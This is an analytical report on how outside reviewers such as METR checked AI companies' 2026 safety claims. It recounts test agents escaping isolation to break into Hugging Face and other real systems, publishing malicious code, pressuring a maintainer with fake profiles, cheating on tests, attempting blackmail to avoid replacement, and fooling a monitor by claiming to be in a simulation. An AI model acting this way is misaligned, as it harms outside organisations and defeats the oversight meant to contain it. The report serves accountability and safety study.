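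Some of Anthropic's private answers reassured METR, but others raised new doubts. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this skill, but slightly more likely to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

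Anthropic had also scanned its training tasks for incentives to seek power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. METR then downgraded an objection about the scan from significant to minor.

Anthropic revised its report after reading a draft of METR's review in February, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor objections. One of these was that Anthropic should have said clearly, preferably in a testable form, what abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see which objections the revision answered.

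METR said it would have been less confident in its verdict if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible evidence, but it depends on people noticing incidents. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January 2026, during a misconfigured hacking test. Anthropic missed the incident in its first search of about 141,000 records, and in August it found the overlooked records while assembling material for METR.

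The January incident does not contradict what METR wrote about public use, because it happened in a test. But Anthropic had not yet identified it when METR finished its review in March, so even a reviewer with access to everything the company knew would have missed it. Anthropic later found the overlooked records by preparing them for someone else, which is evidence that review can help before the reviewer reads anything.

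### A survey of 16 employees

The next review was less favorable to Anthropic. In its February 2026 risk report, the company had argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Most of the company's older tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

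METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the questions, which Anthropic had shared privately. The most important was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would still have got the result it wanted, even though the risk would not have been very low.

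The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. Anthropic told them in the survey that the results were one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4 for AI research. The table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold. Its system card had already disclosed that five of them first gave a more worrying answer and that the company followed up with them. METR thought these follow-ups could push people towards answers implying less risk, especially since Anthropic did not follow up with those who had given reassuring answers. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure here, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

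Anthropic also told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question afterwards, which readers of the system card could not have known. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

METR agreed with the "very low" rating but concluded that the report did not adequately support it. METR agreed because its own tests supported the rating and nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. A company can therefore publish a correct safety claim without good evidence for it, and readers will miss this if they check only whether the reviewer agreed.

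METR objected to Anthropic's reasoning as well as its survey. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate AI research, but a model that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up progress dramatically, which could lead to the same dangers. METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the missing answer and published a second version of its review that assumed the correction, though this would not address the survey's other problems.

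### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. METR reviewed the section on misalignment in October and the section on automated research in November, with very different access for each review.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued for eight main claims, including that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also listed limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

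METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Zvi's newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. METR could look for gaps in the report's reasoning, but it could not have found something like the missing survey answer unless Anthropic had included it in the report.

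For the November review, Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company studying how much AI was speeding up its research. They concluded that Anthropic's AI development was going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

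METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two conclusions are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that, from her reading, the models had apparently crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. METR had said in May that Anthropic's argument did not address this possibility.

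METR could tell the public that it read the evidence differently, but Anthropic's own reading still determined what the company did.

Outsiders could not settle the disagreement either. METR said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

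Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival would want details of how a company accelerates its research. But OpenAI published a study of the same subject that month, and Mother Jones found that it contained richer data. On a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress. The difference in results may come from the companies themselves or from their methods, and readers would need more of Anthropic's data to find out.

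### What METR left out of its report on four companies

METR's broadest exercise covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In February and March 2026, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made these deployments hard to shut down.

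METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments, but none of them had the right to approve the final report. METR nevertheless warned that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and explained why in detail.

Any company could have withdrawn before approving the use of its private information, for example because it disliked the findings, and the public would not have learned why, or even that it had taken part. The four companies that stayed may be the ones with the least to hide. Readers cannot infer anything about xAI from its absence, because the terms made a refusal, a withdrawal and the lack of an invitation look the same from outside.

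The companies could also redact their private information or have METR present it anonymously. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this judgment was subjective and that some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note in the text.

METR itself also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. It said it did this because its work depends on strong working relationships with them.

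The reason METR gave for the omissions is more worrying than the omissions themselves, since leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary good editing and METR stands by its conclusions. A reviewer that needs a company's goodwill has a reason to set a higher standard of proof for criticism than for praise, and may do so without noticing. The lack of comparisons also means that customers could not use the report to find out which of the four companies managed its agents best, which removes one of the pressures that Karnofsky hoped would keep companies honest.

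### Reviews of other developers' models

OpenAI has given METR access to several of its models. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an assurance checklist like the one METR later sent to Anthropic. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says these answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. METR also used an AI system to read GPT-5's reasoning, which revealed many cases of cheating but helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

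METR later published a report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI coding model, and a review of OpenAI's methods for gpt-oss, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). In 2026, it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR said that Sol cheated more than any other public model it had assessed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. METR avoided such comparisons in its report on the four companies.

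UK AISI also tested Sol before release and "within hours" found universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of requests, for the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI said it had fixed these jailbreaks before releasing the model to the public, but that does not show how long the next team would need to find others. Unlike METR's work on risk reports, this review tested a safeguard by trying to defeat it, so UK AISI did not need to know whether OpenAI's written argument for the safeguard was sound.

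An outside reviewer can check a company's safety argument only if the company has made one. The Midas Project argued that SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, may have broken California law by releasing Grok 4.5 without a transparency report. A tester could still try to break Grok 4.5's safeguards, but would have no published risk assessment to compare the results with.

### How the terms changed

The companies' control over what METR could publish has changed over the six exercises:

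| METR publication | What the company could do | What changed before publication |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Check the text under a non-disclosure agreement | Anthropic changed nothing |
| March 2026, sabotage | Redact the text or veto publication | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about training |
| May 2026, automated research | Redact the text or veto publication | Anthropic redacted nothing |
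| May 2026, four companies | Redact its own private information or leave silently, but not veto the report | Some supporting details disappeared |
| October 2026, misalignment | Redact the text or veto publication | METR made minor edits after feedback, but Anthropic redacted nothing |
| November 2026, automated research | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed some findings that were important to METR's conclusions |

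Anthropic redacted the most important material in the review for which METR had some of the deepest access. A reviewer who spends 11 weeks inside the company may base its conclusions almost entirely on confidential information, whereas one who reads only a draft report sees little of it. Better access can therefore improve a reviewer's judgement but make it harder for others to check.

A veto can also matter even if the company never uses it, because the reviewer knows about it. Anthropic reduced this problem in the March and May reviews by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way. If the review had not appeared, people could have asked why. The companies in the four-company pilot could leave without prompting that question.

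In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. Later that week, on 15 October, Anthropic announced new terms for METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations.

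Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or safety practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what the company removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six work in isolation even from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic.

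Most reviewers get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Reviewers in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Reviewers in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still require redactions that they may dispute.
- Reviewers in the top tier, which METR uses, have similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

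SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, so Anthropic still has a veto over an outside review of one of the most serious dangers the company writes about.

The November review does not seem to fit the new terms exactly. METR wrote that Anthropic could redact *any* non-public information from it, which is much broader than the categories announced in October. Mother Jones treats the 11-week investigation as a one-off, separate from the work of the six embedded staff. The embedded staff's first reports will be a better test of whether Anthropic keeps its redactions narrow.

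OpenAI's Sam Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded reviewers, but OpenAI had not yet presented a plan when Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* described Anthropic's new arrangement. OpenAI's programme with four outside organisations followed in November and drew complaints about narrow access.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewers

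METR accepts no money from Anthropic or other AI companies. Tom's Hardware reports that it depends on donations from individuals, charitable foundations and public bodies, including UK AISI. This gives METR an advantage over an ordinary auditor, because Anthropic cannot threaten to take its fees elsewhere.

Anthropic can still stop cooperating. It compares its embedded reviewers to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that banks cannot choose or dismiss their examiners, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their reviewers and METR's access depends on company policy.

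Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review, which gives SecureBio a reason to avoid upsetting the company. Nobody has reported that SecureBio softened its work as a result. Anthropic could remove this incentive by deciding on access before it sees the findings.

Faculty, Accenture's AI business, may have a larger conflict of interest. Anthropic is arranging for Faculty to evaluate its models, and according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Anthropic says that reviewers should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic would need to explain how Faculty meets this standard, given its parent company's joint project with Anthropic.

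METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. During the November research, one co-author was offered a job at Anthropic and declined it. METR has since changed its policy to require anyone in this situation to withdraw from the work. None of its employees held shares in Anthropic at the time.

Some professional ties date from the origin of safety frameworks. Karnofsky worked with METR on that idea in 2023, and two years later he co-wrote with three others the sabotage report that METR reviewed. METR's published criticism, especially in its May review, is some evidence that such ties have not silenced it. Still, Anthropic would gain more from METR's approval if the public knew that METR could lose its access only for breaking agreed rules.

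### What reviewers have to take on trust

METR's access has let it find errors of reasoning and some honest mistakes of fact, but it would have had more trouble catching a deliberate lie. In 2025, Anthropic wrote the checklist answers, supplied the evidence behind some of them and asked for volunteers for the interviews. One employee interview would have been weak protection if the company had wanted to deceive METR about how it trained Opus 4.

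The day before Anthropic announced its new terms, METR proposed that developers let reviewers interview employees privately. Such interviews could help, because employees may know about problems that the company's written answers omit. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches before he resigned in protest. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi quotes him as saying that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". A reviewer who could speak in confidence to people like Robinson would learn about their concerns while they still worked on the reports.

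Working inside the company should also reduce how much METR has to take on trust. The six employees can look at internal systems instead of waiting for Anthropic to select documents. For example, they might read the original survey conversations that METR saw only in summary, or check whether a search for incidents left out a set of records.

But one assumption on METR's 2025 checklist would remain hard to verify. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm that its model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between the pieces of visible text it produced. A model that did might reason about deceiving its developer without writing the reasoning down, and monitors that read its chain of thought could miss it. Checking this properly would probably require knowledge of the model's architecture, which was off limits under the October terms.

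Anthropic keeps the architecture private because METR's staff may also work with its competitors. According to Clubic, the company says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Anthropic therefore still decides when METR can check one of the assumptions behind METR's judgement of the company's monitoring.

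## Whether the incidents of 2026 contradicted earlier claims

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into the computers of real organisations during tests. Outsiders could then compare each company's earlier published claims about its models with the models' behaviour. Few of those claims were literally false, because most concerned catastrophes or released products, and the break-ins were smaller and happened in testing.

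Most of the evidence comes from these two companies because both published long accounts of what went wrong. Meta also said in the following weeks that its models had hacked real-world systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Meta's rating of Muse Spark concerned chemical and biological weapons, so the admission doesn't contradict it.

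### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability and had tried to isolate them from the internet, but they reached it anyway. Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on these models broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for solutions to their test tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

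Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These unsolved tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems.

In February, OpenAI had written that it could not rule out High ability in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex. The break-in is consistent with that warning, and a reader who took it seriously would have been less surprised by what newer models could do. But the warning covered the model's ability, not whether OpenAI could contain its models during testing.

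An internal research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, played a smaller part. OpenAI (2026) said publicly on 28 July that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face, which may have reassured customers. OpenAI never intended to release the internal model, so it would not normally have had a system card, and someone who had read every OpenAI system card would have learned little about it.

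METR had come closer to describing this danger. Its May report on four companies, including OpenAI, concluded that AI agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments inside those companies but could not make them hard to shut down. In July, OpenAI's agents used other organisations' computers for days without the company's knowledge, and OpenAI contained them within about a day of its first alert. METR had also hedged its conclusion, but it described a kind of event that people could watch for.

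Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, but did not know which model the agent used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The company linked the break-in to its own agents the next day and disclosed this on 21 July. The Decoder reported at the time that security teams at both companies had detected and halted the breach simultaneously, which does not fit OpenAI's later chronology.

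OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the internal service that hosted the message board. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that the test could continue. The agents kept using the service so heavily that it failed on 4 July, and OpenAI took it offline on 5 July. Hacking tests resumed two days later.

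OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the message board or its significance. It admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It published this chronology on 26 August, three months after the first observation.

### Break-ins by Anthropic's models

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company reviewed 141,006 runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model had each gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest incidents dated from April.

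Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which built the tests, had left the connection open. Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the repository removed it about an hour later.

Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic called its search "proactive", although OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it. The office of US Representative Casar objected that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

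The search missed the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic found in August and disclosed in September. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe. Separately, UK AISI revealed on 4 August that agents running on Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a test. According to Rep. Casar's office, one agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake profiles to pressure the person overseeing it.

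In February, Anthropic had rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Nobody at the company had yet noticed the January break-in. The rating concerned catastrophic sabotage, so the break-in does not make it false. But readers could reasonably have assumed that Anthropic knew what the model had done in its own tests. Anthropic had also used nearly the same words for Opus 4 in 2025, so readers could not tell from the phrase whether the newer model was more dangerous.

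Anthropic's next rating was more informative. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview very low but higher than for earlier models, and warned that the model was sometimes willing to misbehave to finish difficult tasks. Anthropic later identified a similar tendency, which it calls recklessness, in the break-ins. The April warning concerned a different model, but readers could have used it to anticipate how related models might fail.

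In the June system card covering Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that "breaking our cybersecurity safeguards is extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Mythos 5 attacked real systems in a test that did not use those safeguards, so the attack does not contradict the claim. Anthropic later found that the filters on its released models would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July. But Anthropic regularly runs these tests before releasing a model, so when it published the card, it probably had a record of the Mythos 5 attack but did not yet know what the record contained.

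### An explanation that Anthropic withdrew

On 30 July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the testing setup, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It wrote that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation.

For its later assessment, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from chosen points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual results from the run to separate copies of the model, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the attack.

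Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. The company wrote that it had relied on the model's own statements and "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed." In July, it overlooked a limit it had publicly acknowledged since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully reflect what it is doing.

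Later tests weakened another encouraging finding from July. The internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped its attack after it identified its target as real. Anthropic said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, though it wanted more tests. When Anthropic reran the model, the attack continued in most cases, so the original stop may have been chance.

Anthropic says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That is a fair reason to publish an incomplete account, and the July post did say it reflected the company's current understanding. But Anthropic could have reported the misconfiguration and the damage just as quickly without saying what the models had believed.

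### Comparing the claims with the events

Anthropic's August risk report disclosed a different kind of failure, in which the company processed conversations with contractors for eleven months without its filters for biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The conversations involved about 50,000 people giving feedback on Anthropic's models. Anthropic had warned in 2025 that "No classifier is perfect". This warning covered the risk that a filter would miss a dangerous request, but not the risk that the filter wouldn't be running.

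| Earlier claim | What happened | Literally false? | Could it mislead a reasonable reader? | Did the stated limits cover this failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026: it "cannot rule out" High hacking ability in GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July | No | Not about ability, but possibly about control during tests | They covered the ability but not the escape from a test |
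| Anthropic, February 2026: sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is "very low but not negligible" | An early version had broken into a real system in January | No | Yes, about what Anthropic knew | No |
| Anthropic, April 2026: risk from Mythos Preview is very low but higher than before | Other Claude models broke into three organisations | No | Less than the February rating | Yes, it warned of misbehaviour on hard tasks |
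| Anthropic, June 2026: breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult" | Mythos 5 attacked real systems in a test without them | No | Possibly, about how safe the model was in testing | No |
| Anthropic, May 2025: "No classifier is perfect" | Contractors' conversations bypassed the weapons filters for eleven months | No | Yes, about where the filters were running | No |
| Anthropic, July 2026: the break-ins were closer to an operational failure | Further tests pointed to misalignment | Yes, in Anthropic's later view | Yes | Only through a general note that details might change |

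The answers about reasonable readers are matters of judgement, but the claims differ fairly clearly. Anthropic's April warning described a behaviour and compared the model with its predecessors, so readers had something to look for. The February rating and the remark about classifiers would have been just as true if none of these failures had happened.

The only claim Anthropic withdrew was an explanation of past events. It was specific enough for further tests to contradict, which makes it better in one respect than the ratings Anthropic kept.

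Defenders of those ratings can reasonably say that Anthropic was estimating the chance of a catastrophe and never promised there would be no smaller incidents. But people can test the reasons behind such an estimate without waiting for a catastrophe. One of Anthropic's reasons is that its monitors would probably catch a model that tried to do serious harm.

### From "very low" to "low"

In a risk report published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The rating concerns models acting on their own in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by undermining safety research or escaping the company's control.

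Anthropic defines this risk as expected catastrophic harm after safeguards have done their work. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how it divides most of the risk into several kinds of misalignment and breaks each into three factors:

expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic's main claims use words such as "low" and "very unlikely" instead of giving each factor a number, which would let it calculate a total. thezvi found no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium" risk, and would himself lean towards "medium". So there was no published rule for how many incidents, or what kind, would raise the rating.

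Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and that it chose "low" as a precaution because it had become less certain. But the report also calls the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low". If "low" means the same thing in both places, the total risk could not be "very low", since it cannot be smaller than one of its parts. As thezvi points out, Anthropic would then have needed to choose "low" even without the July incidents.

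The same report does give numbers for another danger. In its chapter on weapons, Anthropic estimates the chance that a well-resourced group would create and release a new pathogen much worse than Covid-19:

| Step | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A group attempts it | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| The weapon is used within a decade | 5% | 20% |
| All three, for one group | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |

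Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends are ten times those for one group, which suggests that Anthropic assumed about ten such groups. A critic can dispute the number of groups or any of the percentages. For example, thezvi thinks the estimate for use is far too low.

Anthropic describes the biological risk as low but not negligible, although the top of its range is 400 times the bottom. "Low" can therefore cover very different levels of danger, even when Anthropic gives numbers. Anthropic gives no comparable range for misalignment, so readers cannot assume that "low" means the same thing there.

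thezvi also reports that Anthropic retroactively changed a February rating from "very low" to "low". He cites this from section 4, the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, so the correction probably concerns that danger and not misalignment. In that case, Anthropic has withdrawn one of its earlier risk ratings, which is rarer and more useful to readers than a new rating for a new period.

Later evidence weakened one of the arguments behind the misalignment rating. Anthropic had argued that a model attempting serious harm would probably have to try several times and that monitors would catch at least one attempt. After the report appeared, Anthropic tested part of its monitoring on the July cases. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, and Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the incident. Like the model, the monitor had treated the model's repeated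 statements that it was in a simulation as true. When staff removed the model's reasoning, leaving only the model's instructions, its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Anthropic also disclosed in the August report that it had accidentally exposed its models' written reasoning to its grading process, which can make that reasoning less useful to monitors. This happened in 5.1% of the training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% of those for Mythos 5. Anthropic had believed it had removed almost all such leaks, but it kept finding more. METR had caught a similar mistake during its 2025 review.

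None of this shows that "low" is wrong, and METR agreed with the rating in October. Still, raising the rating was a useful admission that Anthropic's confidence had fallen, since the company could have argued that the old rating still applied.

### Decisions that changed after a test

Axios reports that the higher rating did not lead Anthropic to slow development broadly. The company has no plans to release Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. But thezvi lists several possible reasons for this, including that Anthropic may have designed the model for internal work, so the lack of release plans is weak evidence that a safety test stopped a release.

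Anthropic's training of the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a clearer example. A faulty dataset taught an early version to misbehave as well as to report misbehaviour. In tests where staff had written harmful conduct into the model's earlier answers, this version was about twice as likely to continue it as Mythos Preview was at a comparable stage. Fixing the fault largely corrected the behaviour, but Anthropic still restarted training from a point before the fault.

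The restart was not enough to make Mythos 5 behave well in all situations. When Anthropic later simulated the conditions of the model's July case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because an automated tester was set up to provoke misbehaviour and the models were correct when they identified the situation as simulated.

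In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI's agents had failed in a similar way in July, when they attacked systems unrelated to their instructions.

Earlier in September, OpenAI had cautioned that although GPT-6 Astra made no unauthorised attacks in one test, this did not show that the model would respect every limit on its authority. The newer model's failure does not contradict the reported result, but it concerns the property OpenAI had said was unproven. A customer who had read that caveat would have had good reason to ask for new tests before giving an updated model more freedom.

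OpenAI gave up a planned release, which is stronger evidence than Anthropic's change of rating that a company will act on a bad result. The test's own contribution is less clear, because the July break-in had already put OpenAI under pressure to be cautious. To judge whether OpenAI would make the same decision again, outsiders would need to know how often the model exceeded its authority and what rate the company would have accepted.

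## Whether investors and the public are told the same thing

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of this filing is the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks. Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026, ten weeks after its August risk report. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anyone can now compare what the company tells investors with what it tells users.

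SpaceX, which owns xAI, also published a prospectus in 2026. OpenAI has not, so Anthropic provides most of the evidence.

### Why companies warn investors

SEC rules require a company to describe the material factors that make its shares risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The SEC discourages generic warnings and requires a summary of at most two pages when the risk section is longer than 15 pages.

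The Securities Act of 1933 gives companies a stronger reason to disclose. Buyers can sue if the registration statement contained a false statement of material fact, or left out a fact needed to keep it from misleading them. They don't have to prove that the company was dishonest or careless. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company cannot. California's AI law is more lenient because it has a good-faith exception.

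Investors' claims could also be much larger than the penalties under California's law, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold its shares in November, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). If buyers learned that a statement about its safeguards was false, and the share price fell 10% below the offering price as a result, they could claim about $8.1 billion, assuming they still held all the shares. That amount would be lower if Anthropic could prove that part of the fall had other causes.

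Warnings can also protect a company from liability for its predictions. In a 1993 case about bonds for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino, the issuer had said in the prospectus that it believed the casino would earn enough to cover its debts. It had also warned that the casino had no operating history and that nobody had run one so large in Atlantic City. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the bondholders' lawsuit because these warnings were specific to the prediction, and a general warning that investments are risky would not have been enough.

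Congress created a similar protection by statute in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings, so Anthropic and SpaceX can rely only on the courts' version for their prospectuses. Neither version protects a false statement about something that has already happened.

### What Anthropic told each audience

In its June 2026 system card covering Mythos 5, Anthropic called its cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult to break. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company's prospectus warned investors more broadly that people might get around its filters and monitoring, that the safeguards might be out of date, or that someone might disable them by accident. Investors therefore had a reason to ask whether the safeguards were switched on, in addition to worrying about the clever attackers who would have concerned a reader of the system card.

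Anthropic was also blunter with investors about releases. It told them it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough, and that it may fail to identify capabilities it should restrict. It may discover some abilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain the model, as The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports. In its system cards, Anthropic presents release decisions as applications of its safety framework. Both descriptions are accurate, but the system cards include the test results, so readers can dispute a particular judgement.

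On the pace of development, later evidence has supported Anthropic's warning to investors more than its risk report. In the August report, Anthropic considered the catastrophic risk from automated research low. In October, it told investors that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". It also said its indicators can lag, so it might notice a major acceleration only afterwards, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA*. The next month, METR agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

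The system cards give more useful detail than investor filings about how models behave. Anthropic told investors that models could "resist shutdown" and engage in "blackmail", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. Researchers can criticise that scenario as contrived or try to repeat the test, but a general warning about blackmail doesn't give them enough detail to do either.

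Some warnings to investors cover matters that system cards rarely do. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This would matter to the victims as well as to investors. In the same filing, where parents are unlikely to look for advice on chatbots, Anthropic acknowledged that nobody fully understands how regular use of its products affects mental health and cognitive development, and that the risks may be especially serious for children.

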